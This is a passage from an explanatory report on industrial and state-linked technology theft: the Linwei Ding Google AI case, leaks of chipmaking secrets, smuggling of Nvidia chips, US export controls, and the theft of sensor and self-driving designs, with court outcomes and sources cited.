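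Even that later evidence did not persuade the judge. There was no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues worked for the government or that he planned to give the secrets to anyone who did. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge thought the evidence only suggested that by the autumn Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Charging the December download as a separate act would have solved the problem of timing, but it probably would not have changed the judge's view of what the evidence showed.

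Prosecutors had stronger evidence against Hao Zhang than against Ding. Zhang had discussed his plans with an official at a Chinese university before he left his American employer, while Ding's messages from 2022 were to a recruiter and the chairman of a private start-up. In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, two defence lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), write that a defendant's ineptitude can also weaken the case that he meant to help a state. The judge in Ding's case had described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

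Prosecutors can use computer logs and seized files to prove copying, but they have to infer what the thief intended at the time, and an engineer may steal first and look for a customer later. A foreign intelligence service could also work through a private company to hide its role, which might leave evidence much like that against Ding. The acquittal therefore does not show that China would have gained nothing, since the government could have benefited from the theft if Zhisuan had built its platform and sold it to state customers.

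Clear state ownership of the defendant doesn't guarantee a conviction either. In July 2026 the Justice Department permanently dropped its 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang, the state-owned group that had bought DuPont's secrets, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

### Sentence, sanctions and appeals

On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervision. He also ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, while the defence wanted three months of home confinement so he could look after his eight-year-old son. Federal sentencing guidelines recommended no more than six months. The guidelines recommend longer sentences for larger financial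 losses, so the court probably did not attribute a large loss to the theft.

The judge thought six months was too little. He called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" and said that a sentence without prison would not deter Ding or others. That description is hard to reconcile with "feeble", unless he meant that Ding copied the files methodically but had a poor plan for using them.

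The State Department could punish the companies involved without proof that a government had benefited. On 19 October it imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which covers foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets. The government first used that law in February, against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of the five Chinese entities' shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

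The sanctions can have little effect on Zhisuan, which Ding's lawyers had already described as defunct. MiraclePlus has more to lose because it backs many other start-ups. It denied investing in Zhisuan and said it had received no warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. The denial conflicts with the investment agreement in the indictment, unless MiraclePlus signed it but never paid. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

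Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal on the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* calls the standard for the government's appeal demanding, but the appeals court has to view the evidence in the light most favourable to prosecutors and ask whether any rational jury could have convicted. If it thinks one could, it can restore the jury's verdict without a new trial, and Ding would then face sentencing for economic espionage.

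## AI chips and the knowledge of how to make them

Ding took specifications for Google's own chips, but a thief can use them only if he has a factory able to make chips of that quality. Very few companies run one, and the most advanced factories all depend on machines from a single Dutch supplier. A state that cannot buy enough AI chips can smuggle them or learn to make its own. Smuggling gives it chips it can use immediately, but only as many as it can bring in. Engineers could use stolen manufacturing knowledge to make millions of chips, but they would first need years of practice with rare machines and materials.

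Suppose a state could either smuggle 100,000 chips a year, or spend eight years learning to make them and then produce a million a year. Smuggling would bring in 800,000 chips during those eight years, but the total number of chips made would exceed the total smuggled before the end of the ninth. A large state can do both, and use the smuggled chips until it can make its own.

### Who holds the secrets at each step

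Nvidia and AMD design AI chips but pay other companies to make them. Their engineers decide how to arrange billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic, and send the plans to a manufacturer as files. A thief could copy the files, but they fit one factory's process, so another factory would have to rework them.

The factory uses light to print the plans onto a disc of silicon called a wafer, a process known as lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines suitable for mass production. The machines fire lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, creating a plasma at 200,000 degrees Celsius, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The plasma gives off EUV light, and mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss guide it to the wafer.

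EUV mirrors are hard to copy because small flaws multiply, so someone who knows the exact specifications may still be unable to make them. A good mirror reflects only about 70 per cent of the light, which leaves 2.8 per cent (0.7^10) after ten mirrors. If a copyist's mirrors each reflect 60 per cent, only 0.6 per cent gets through, about a fifth as much.

Fabrication turns the printed wafer into chips by repeatedly etching, coating and cleaning it. The manufacturer keeps the recipe secret, including the order of the steps and the temperature, gas and timing for each. In a recipe with 600 steps, 55 per cent of the chips survive to the end if each step leaves 99.9 per cent of them undamaged, but only 5 per cent survive if each step leaves 99.5 per cent undamaged. A thief who has the recipe still has to find the small faults in his own factory that cause such losses.

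An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. Manufacturers build the stacks from DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers and phones, so a company that learns to make good DRAM has part of what it needs to make HBM.

| Step | Leading companies | What they keep secret | What a thief would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
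| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | Circuit plans and some of the software | A factory able to make the chip |
| Lithography | ASML, with mirrors from Zeiss | How to build and align the light source and optics | Very precise parts, and suppliers able to make them |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | The settings and order of hundreds of steps | Similar machines, and years of finding faults |
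| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | DRAM recipes and ways of stacking chips | Good DRAM, and machines to join the layers |

### TSMC's 2-nanometre process

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips for Nvidia and Apple. Its 2-nanometre process is one of the most advanced in the world. (The name refers to a generation of technology and no longer measures any part of the chip.) In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors arrested six people over the theft of secrets about the process. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them had worked for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that makes chipmaking machines and counts TSMC among its most important customers.

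That man, Chen Li-ming, had been a TSMC engineer before he joined Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit. The judge found that he had used his friendships with former colleagues to get the material, which he photographed and copied, according to an Associated Press report on WOKV's website. Prosecutors said he wanted to help Tokyo Electron improve its etching machines so that TSMC would buy them for the new process.

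On 27 April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to 10 years in prison under Taiwan's National Security Act. Three TSMC engineers received sentences of two, three and six years, Taiwan News reported, and a Tokyo Electron employee received a suspended sentence of 10 months. The court also fined Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit NT$150 million (about $5 million) but suspended enforcement for three years. The unit told Reuters in May that it would not appeal (Lee, 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*). Tokyo Electron maintains that no confidential data leaked, according to the DIGITIMES report *TSMC 2nm leak case results in NT$150M fine for TEL* (Chen, 2026). The company presumably means that no data left its possession, since the court had just convicted its former employee of collecting the data.

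Nobody in this case seems to have been working for China, although Taiwan wrote its law largely with China in mind. A maker of etching machines needs only the details of the steps its machines perform, because it already has engineers who can use that information. A Chinese chipmaker without EUV machines would have learned much less of use from the same photographs.

### Korean memory recipes in China

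ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading DRAM maker, is the best example of stolen chipmaking knowledge that turned into a product. On 22 April 2026 a South Korean court said it had sentenced a former Samsung researcher to seven years in prison for leaking a "national core technology" to CXMT, according to Reuters' *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Samsung engineer sentenced to 7 years in prison* reported that he had passed on more than 600 steps for making 10-nanometre-class DRAM in return for about $2 million.

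He was one of ten people prosecutors indicted in December 2025, some of them members of CXMT's development team. SamMobile (2025) reports that the leak enabled CXMT to make this class of memory from 2023. DIGITIMES's *Ex-Samsung executive sentenced for alleged 18nm DRAM tech leak to CXMT* reports that in February 2025 the same court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison and a fine of 200 million won in a case over an earlier generation, 18-nanometre DRAM.

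Besides the documents, CXMT had three other former Samsung employees in key research posts, all of whom prosecutors charged, according to Chen and Hsiao in *Samsung ex-employees indicted for leaking DRAM tech to CXMT*. It could also buy foreign chipmaking machines and had state money. Even so, it took about seven years from its founding in 2016 to reach 10-nanometre-class production. It has since become a serious business, and in June 2026 Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, expected its stock market listing to be the largest by any Chinese chip company.

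Prosecutors estimated that the leak cost Samsung about 5 trillion won ($3.6 billion) in revenue in 2024 alone. That figure is hard to check, because nobody knows how much memory CXMT would have sold if it had worked out the steps by itself a few years later.

SK Hynix, the largest maker of HBM, has had leaks too. In May 2025 South Korean prosecutors indicted a former employee of its Chinese subsidiary who, they said, had photographed about 11,000 documents before applying for a job at HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design company. Some of the documents described hybrid bonding, a way of joining chips that can make HBM stacks thinner and faster. This knowledge could be more valuable to Huawei than another DRAM recipe, because Huawei designs AI chips that need HBM.

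### Former ASML engineers and the Chinese prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. The team included former ASML employees, who had reverse-engineered the company's machines and worked in the laboratory under false names. Many were Chinese-born and recently retired, so they knew a great deal and had few professional ties left. China's recruitment drive for foreign-based chip experts began in 2019 and offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) or more.

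People familiar with the project told Reuters that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without these recruits. The engineers could also examine real components, because intermediaries bought parts of older ASML machines second-hand. About 100 recent graduates disassembled and reassembled parts while a camera over each desk recorded their work.

It is unclear how much of this was theft. Reverse engineering a purchased part is usually lawful, and ASML says it cannot control where former employees work, though their contracts forbid them to reveal its secrets. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had taken legal action against the engineers on the project. Even winning a case may not help much. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a Chinese former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but the defendant filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents,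 continues to operate in Beijing with government support.

The prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. It was many times larger than ASML's machines, which are about the size of a school bus. It lagged behind them mainly because the researchers could not get optics as good as Zeiss's. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

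ASML took 18 years to get from its first extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prototype in 2001 to commercial chips. China should be faster because it knows the approach works and has engineers who have done it before. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, still thinks high-volume production within a decade is unlikely, according to The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*. ASML's machines have more than 100,000 components, and a factory also needs light-sensitive coatings and suitable masks, which carry the chip pattern.

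Most of the Reuters account comes from two unnamed people, but a Huawei executive, Richard Yu, has since confirmed part of it. In October 2026 he told foreign journalists that China was developing its own EUV equipment, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). He gave no date.

That month a Chinese start-up, Langdao Silex, claimed that its own EUV light source produced more than 15 watts. ASML was selling 250-watt-class sources by 2019, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. With the same mirrors, a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long as a 250-watt one to expose each wafer. The real gap is probably wider, because the start-up seems to have measured its light at the plasma, whereas ASML measures it after the losses on the way to the optics.

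### Smuggled chips

Smuggling AI chips requires none of the expertise needed to make them. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. They falsified the shipping papers and received more than $50 million in transfers from China. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN".

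A price from another case gives a rough idea of how many chips this was. Greg Lui, a California businessman whom the FBI arrested in October 2026, allegedly ordered 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. Such servers usually hold eight chips, so the price was about $35,000 per chip, including its share of the server. At that price, $160 million buys about 4,500 chips. The true number is probably somewhat lower, since the H200 costs more.

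By the standards of a leading American developer, 4,500 H100s is a small number. xAI opened its Colossus data centre in 2024 with 100,000, about 22 times as many. But DeepSeek says the final training of V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. A developer with 4,500 H100s could do that much work in less than a month.

#### The cases of 2026

Several later cases are larger. Prosecutors accuse Lui of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million in 2023 and 2024, some to the Chinese government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). He allegedly claimed that the servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where exports did not need a licence at the time.

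In March, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder Wally Liaw, over the alleged diversion of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), Super Micro's own compliance staff counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors say the group fooled them with dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. If each real server held eight chips, the servers would have contained nearly 17,000.

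A Taiwanese broker in the same case, Willy Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in November. Prosecutors have a recording of him and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a government inspection. Taiwan has brought its own case against nine people and alleges that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips reached China.

American officials have also looked into whether a foreign agent got close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He resigned on 12 November 2026 after newspapers reported his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia chips. Associated Press' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* says the New York Times had reported that US intelligence agencies believed she was passing information to Beijing. China denies it, and officials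 disagree about how strong the evidence is, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang*.

Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. According to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026), President Trump said the attorney general had confirmed there was no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review* reports that the company's independent investigation continues. The US government has since put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist over alleged diversion of chips to China. Megaspeed had said in December 2025 that there was no evidence of such exports.

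#### How many chips get through

Court cases cover only the smugglers who were caught. In 2025 CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The Hao Global shipments would be about 3 per cent of that central estimate. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China in three months. At Lui's price that would be about 28,000 chips, but the number was probably lower because many were newer, more expensive models.

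Some reports are harder to judge. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was training a model on thousands of smuggled Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. Smugglers had allegedly set up "phantom" data centres in Southeast Asia, waited for inspectors to approve them, then dismantled them and moved the servers to China. Nvidia told reporters it had seen nothing to substantiate this, according to The Cipher Brief.

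### What the United States allows China to buy

As of early December 2026, Chinese companies may buy Nvidia's H200 and AMD's similar MI325X only if the US Commerce Department licenses the sale. Under a January 2026 rule, the department decides case by case instead of presuming it will refuse. The US government also receives a 25 per cent fee. Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips remain off limits. ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

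Between December 2025 and May 2026 the department approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million chips that companies had applied to ship. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the licence records on 19 November (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Tencent had approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000 and Baidu for 43,000. All three are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to China's military, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

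Few of these chips seem to have arrived. *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the records list them as "Approved, not shipped". A Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping the H200 to China. If all the approved chips were delivered, they would equal more than six years of smuggling at CNAS's central estimate, so licensing decisions could easily matter more than smuggling.

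Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. A new rule, in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. Sending advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil now requires a licence too, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The rule also covers chips already in a data centre if the operator starts renting them to Chinese customers above the limit, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

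The same rule formally ended the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system, which the government had never enforced. That system included an export control on model weights, which the new rule dropped (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

### How export controls change the incentives

Export controls make chips scarcer in China but no less useful, so buyers there will pay more than the American price. A smuggler who bought servers for $7.6 million and sold them in China for 50% more would make $3.8 million on each shipment that got through, and would break even if officials seized one in three. If the controls were lifted, his customers could buy from Nvidia and his profit would disappear.

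Controls on chipmaking machines also make the knowledge of how to build them more valuable. A chipmaker that cannot buy an EUV machine must learn to build one, not just operate it, which makes ASML's engineers and suppliers much more attractive targets. Stolen training methods, by contrast, are less useful to a state that is short of chips.

The theft of chipmaking secrets predates US export controls. When the United States introduced its main limits on AI chips in October 2022, ASML had already won its trade secret case and China had been recruiting foreign-based chip experts for three years. A state that wants its own chip industry has reason to steal manufacturing knowledge even when it can buy the chips.

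#### Whether controls slow China or push it to catch up

The best evidence that export controls work comes from people with knowledge of China's EUV project, who told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. Without EUV, Chinese factories have to print fine patterns in several passes with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. A layer that needs four passes takes four times as much machine time, and every pass is another chance to misalign the pattern. The Korea Herald reports that the extra costs are putting financial pressure on CXMT and on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker.

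Opponents argue that controls give Chinese companies a reason to replace foreign suppliers they would otherwise have kept using. ASML's finance chief made this argument against the MATCH Act, a proposed American law that would also reduce his company's sales. China says that the restrictions have strengthened its own AI industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, but it would have reason to say so even if they were working.

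The machines China has built are better evidence for the opponents' view. By July 2026 a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing DUV machines, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines are still far behind ASML's, but they would keep some Chinese factories supplied if Western governments banned more exports.

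Both sides can be right, because controls harm China's chip supply years before domestic replacements are ready. They have probably left China with fewer and worse chips in the 2020s than it would otherwise have had, but with a better chance of making its own in the 2030s. How much they improved that chance is uncertain, since Beijing wanted self-sufficiency anyway. The case for controls is strongest if the next few years of AI development matter most, and it weakens if the competition lasts long enough for factories to start using Chinese-made EUV machines.

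## Sensors, robots and self-driving vehicles

Export controls cover many of the sensors that weapons and vehicles use to detect their surroundings, so a state that cannot buy a good sensor has reason to steal its design. As with chips, the state must then learn to manufacture it. But even without manufacturing anything, a state that learns how an enemy's sensor works may find a way to hide from it.

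### How the main sensors work

Everything warm gives off infrared light, and the light from hotter things peaks at shorter wavelengths. The peak wavelength in micrometres is roughly 2,900 divided by the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). The ground, at about 300 kelvins, peaks at about 10 micrometres, while missile exhaust at 1,500 kelvins peaks at about 2 micrometres. A satellite sensor tuned to the shorter wavelengths can therefore pick out a launch against the Earth.

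In the satellite's sensor, infrared light knocks electrons loose in a crystal. The crystal's own heat does the same, which creates a false signal. In the simplest approximation, the false signal is proportional to:

exp(−*E* ÷ *kT*)

Here *E* is the energy needed to free an electron, *T* is the temperature, and *k* is a constant that converts temperature into energy. For a crystal that responds to light of up to 5 micrometres, *E* is about 0.25 electronvolts. Cooling it from room temperature to 80 kelvins (−193 °C) would reduce the false signal by a factor of about 350 billion. The reduction is much smaller in real crystals because defects also release electrons. Makers therefore guard their methods for growing crystals with few defects and the design of the cooler.

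The crystal sits on a readout integrated circuit, a silicon chip with a tiny circuit for each pixel. Each circuit collects its pixel's electrons and turns them into a voltage, which a converter turns into a number. In many designs a bead of soft metal joins each pixel to its circuit, so a sensor of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million joints. If 99.99 per cent of them work, 100 pixels are dead, and at 99.9 per cent the number rises to 1,000. A thief can copy the layout from a drawing, but he has to learn in his own factory how to make the joints reliably.

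Each pixel responds slightly differently to the same heat, so the maker has to calibrate every one. Suppose one pixel reads 1,000 when the sensor faces a plate at 20 °C and 1,400 when the plate is at 40 °C, while its neighbour reads 1,080 and 1,560. The neighbour reads 80 units higher at 20 °C and responds 1.2 times as strongly to the change in temperature. Without corrections for both differences, the image would show a false warm spot, and a faint missile could disappear among thousands of such spots. The maker also has to know how the corrections drift as the sensor ages.

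A lidar's laser pulse travels to an object 150 metres away and back in a millionth of a second, so a timing error of a billionth of a second misplaces the object by 15 centimetres. A good lidar therefore needs very fast light detectors, and the maker has to align the lasers with them cheaply enough to sell the device to carmakers.

Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog and darkness. The waves spread out on the way to the target and again on the way back, so an aircraft twice as far away returns a sixteenth of the signal power. The converter that turns the echo into numbers can limit the radar's range. One more bit of usable precision halves the smallest voltage the converter can register, and so quarters the smallest power. If the converter is what limits the range, the range grows by a factor of 4^(1/4), or about 1.4.

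Ordinary cameras are cheap and widely sold, so their hardware holds fewer secrets. They record colour and the text on signs, but a single camera does not measure distance, so software has to estimate it.

A vehicle's software then merges the signals. Suppose a camera puts a pedestrian 60 metres away with a typical error of 6 metres, and radar puts her at 50 metres with an error of 2. The standard method weights each estimate by one over the square of its error, so the radar counts nine times as much as the camera and the merged estimate is 51 metres. The formula is in textbooks, but a company keeps secret what it knows about the errors, such as how far to trust the camera at dusk or the lidar in heavy rain, which it learns from a great deal of driving.

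### Why sensors are unlike software as targets

Software cannot recover what a sensor failed to record, so a better algorithm will not find an aircraft that is too dim for the detector to register. An enemy who knows the detector's limits knows how dim his aircraft has to be, or which wavelengths his missile should avoid. He can use this knowledge even if he could never build the sensor himself.

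Such secrets also tend to stay useful for longer than AI training methods do. A satellite may stay in orbit for ten years or more, and its owner can update its software but usually cannot replace its detector.

A foreign state can also obtain the sensor itself by buying one through an intermediary or recovering one from a battlefield. Engineers can cut open a chip, photograph its layers and work out the circuit. In 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone, and Israeli officials said an Iranian drone Israel shot down in 2018 was a copy of it. A sample shows what the maker built but reveals much less about how it grew the crystal or why it rejected other designs. Stolen files can fill those gaps, so having a sample may make the files more valuable.

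Military sensors also get legal protection that most AI software lacks. Sending export-controlled drawings abroad without a licence is a crime in itself, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the drawings were a trade secret.

### Chenguang Gong and the missile sensors

In January 2023 a research company in the Los Angeles area hired Chenguang Gong to manage the design of circuits for its infrared sensors. According to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*, he copied files from his work laptop to personal storage devices from around 30 March until the company dismissed him on 26 April. He took more than 3,600 files, about half of them after accepting a job with one of the company's main competitors.

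Many of the files concerned two readout circuits. One is for satellites that detect missile launches and track ballistic and hypersonic missiles, and the other helps aircraft track threats in poor visibility. Gong also took blueprints for the assemblies that hold and cool the sensors, and files on a new generation of sensors meant to detect stealthy targets. Other blueprints covered sensors that let military aircraft detect and jam heat-seeking missiles. Prosecutors valued the secrets at hundreds of millions of dollars. Many files were labeled "EXPORT CONTROLLED".

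Even a state with no infrared industry of its own might have learned from the files what American satellites and aircraft could not see.

Gong, who was born in China and became a US citizen in 2011, applied to Chinese talent programmes many times between about 2014 and 2022. In 2014, while working for an information technology company in Dallas, he sent a Chinese research institute a plan to make converters like his employer's. He told the programmes that such converters "directly determine the accuracy and range of radar systems", a fair claim when the converter is the weakest part. In 2020 he proposed sensors for military night-vision goggles, and his video presentation included the model number of a sensor made by a defence company he had worked for.

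In a 2019 email he wrote that he "took a risk" by going to China for the programmes, because he worked for an American military company. He thought he could contribute to China's "high-end military integrated circuits".

FBI agents arrested Gong in February 2024. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft on 21 July 2025 and remained free on $1.75 million bail until sentencing, the Justice Department reported at the time. That November, Judge John Walter sentenced him to 46 months in prison, fined him $100,000 and ordered him to pay the company $77,408. That payment is far smaller than the claimed value of the secrets, so it probably covers the company's expenses and not the loss of its technology.

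Because Gong pleaded guilty to ordinary trade secret theft, prosecutors never had to prove that he meant to help China. They argued it anyway at sentencing, describing the theft as the culmination of a long pattern of stealing technology to benefit China's military. His 2019 email is clearer evidence that he wanted to help China than anything prosecutors had from Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, for the period they charged. But Gong wrote it four years before he took the files, and when he took them he was about to join a competitor where they would have been useful. The department's account does not allege that he sent any of them to China.

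### Three engineers from Apple's car project

US prosecutors charged three former Apple engineers with stealing secrets from the company's years-long self-driving car project. Each had found or was seeking work with a Chinese company.

| Engineer | What prosecutors say he took | Next employer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaolang Zhang | A 25-page document with circuit-board drawings | XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars | Pleaded guilty in 2022; 120 days in prison |
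| Jizhong Chen | Photographs of a secure workspace and about 2,000 files | Had applied to a Chinese self-driving company | Pleaded not guilty; case still pending in February 2024 |
| Weibao Wang | The project's entire source code and five other sets of secrets | US subsidiary of a Chinese company | Flew to China in 2018; indicted in 2023 |

Zhang took much more than the 25-page document in the table. *Engineer admits stealing Apple Car trade secrets before trying to flee* (Hearing, 2022) reports that he moved 24 gigabytes of data to his wife's computer and removed circuit boards and a server from Apple. The charge in the Justice Department's *Former Apple Employee Indicted On Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2018) concerned only that document, probably because it is easier to prove that one document is secret than to prove it for thousands. Taking hardware also left traces that copying files does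 not. According to an FBI affidavit, Apple gave investigators camera footage and records of his badge use.

9to5Mac reported that prosecutors asked for a year in prison, but the judge sentenced Zhang to about four months, followed by three years of supervision, and ordered him to pay Apple $146,984. XPeng denied any involvement, according to NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2024).

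On 11 January 2019, a colleague saw Chen taking pictures with a wide-angle lens inside the project's secure workspace. Prosecutors told Bloomberg, the South China Morning Post's source, that he admitted taking them and backing up the files to a personal drive. *Chinese engineer charged in theft of Apple car secrets* (2019) says agents arrested him the day before he was due to fly to China.

Wang had the widest access because he needed many of the project's databases for his work on software that speeds up the labelling of objects in recordings. In 2018, only about 5,000 of Apple's 135,000 employees were allowed to know about the project, and about 2,700 could open any of the databases, according to the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Weibao Wang* (2023). The indictment dates the theft of the source code to August 2016, five months after he joined.

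Wang accepted his new job in November 2017 but did not resign until April 2018. In May, Apple found from its access logs that he had opened large amounts of sensitive material in his last days. When agents searched his home on 27 June, he told them he had no plans to travel, but at 8.34 that evening he bought a one-way ticket to Guangzhou, and he left before midnight. Most of the files named in the charges were last opened after he had started his new job, which is better evidence of use than prosecutors had against Ding. The charges against Wang remain allegations, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China.

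Prosecutors did not charge any of the three with benefiting a foreign state. Their cases resemble Silicon Valley's best-known theft of lidar secrets, despite the Chinese destination. Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving project before leaving to start a company, which Uber soon bought. He pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft in 2020, was sentenced to 18 months in prison and received a presidential pardon before serving the sentence.

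Nobody has shown how much the Apple material helped a competitor. Apple abandoned its car project in February 2024 without having sold a vehicle, even though it had the source code that Wang allegedly took. A company that already sold cars might still have found parts of that code useful.

### Robots and drones

In June 2025 Tesla sued Zhongjie Li, a former engineer on Optimus, its humanoid robot. He had worked on sensors for the robot's hands, which have to detect how hard they are gripping an object and whether it is slipping. Tesla alleged that he copied confidential files to his phones and, within a week of leaving, founded Proception, a California robotics start-up. Tesla did not allege that any state was involved.

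Robot makers can often learn about their rivals without theft. Anyone can buy a G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, and take it apart to see which motors and sensors it uses. Tesla was not yet selling its Optimus robot to the public in 2025, so competitors had no such lawful way to examine the robot's hands.

A state link is much clearer in a drone case from December 2024. Earlier that year a drone had killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. FBI analysts traced its recovered navigation system to an Iranian company run by Mohammad Abedini. Small sensors in such systems measure acceleration and rotation, which helps a drone stay on course when satellite signals fail. Prosecutors said the company's main customer was Iran's Revolutionary Guard. They charged Abedini and Mahdi Sadeghi, an employee of the American chipmaker Analog Devices, with conspiring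 to export electronics to Iran illegally. Italian police arrested Abedini, but Italy let him go home in January 2025.

The charges were for illegal exports, not trade secret theft. A drone maker that needs only a few good components can buy them through a front company.

In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Cui Guanghai, a Chinese national, and John Miller, a Briton, over an alleged plan to smuggle American missiles, drones and an air defence radar to China. Private companies have little use for an air defence radar, so the customer was probably a state. A working radar would have let that state's engineers measure the beam and study the receiver, which they could not do from sales literature.

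### What defence contractors report

Court cases are too few to show which technologies foreign buyers and spies ask about most. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees American companies that handle classified work, has a larger set of records. These companies must report suspicious contacts to the agency, such as an unexplained request for technical data or an offer of paid consulting. Its analysts judge which contacts probably came from foreign intelligence collectors and sort them by technology and method.

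The agency received more than 32,000 such reports in one year and considered 3,000 to 4,000 of them serious, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. DCSA's summary of its latest findings lists aeronautic systems, software and other advanced services as the most sought-after technologies. It attributes 21 per cent of cases to the exploitation of experts, for instance through paid consultations, and 16 per cent to that of business relationships with partners and suppliers.

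Sensors are missing from that short list, perhaps because the agency splits them into separate categories for radars, optics, lasers and acoustic sensors, each of which counts only part of the interest in sensors. Drones fall mainly under aeronautic systems, along with piloted aircraft and their parts, and a contact about a drone's camera could plausibly go into more than one category. The top rank of aeronautic systems is therefore consistent with strong foreign interest in drones but cannot be used to measure it.

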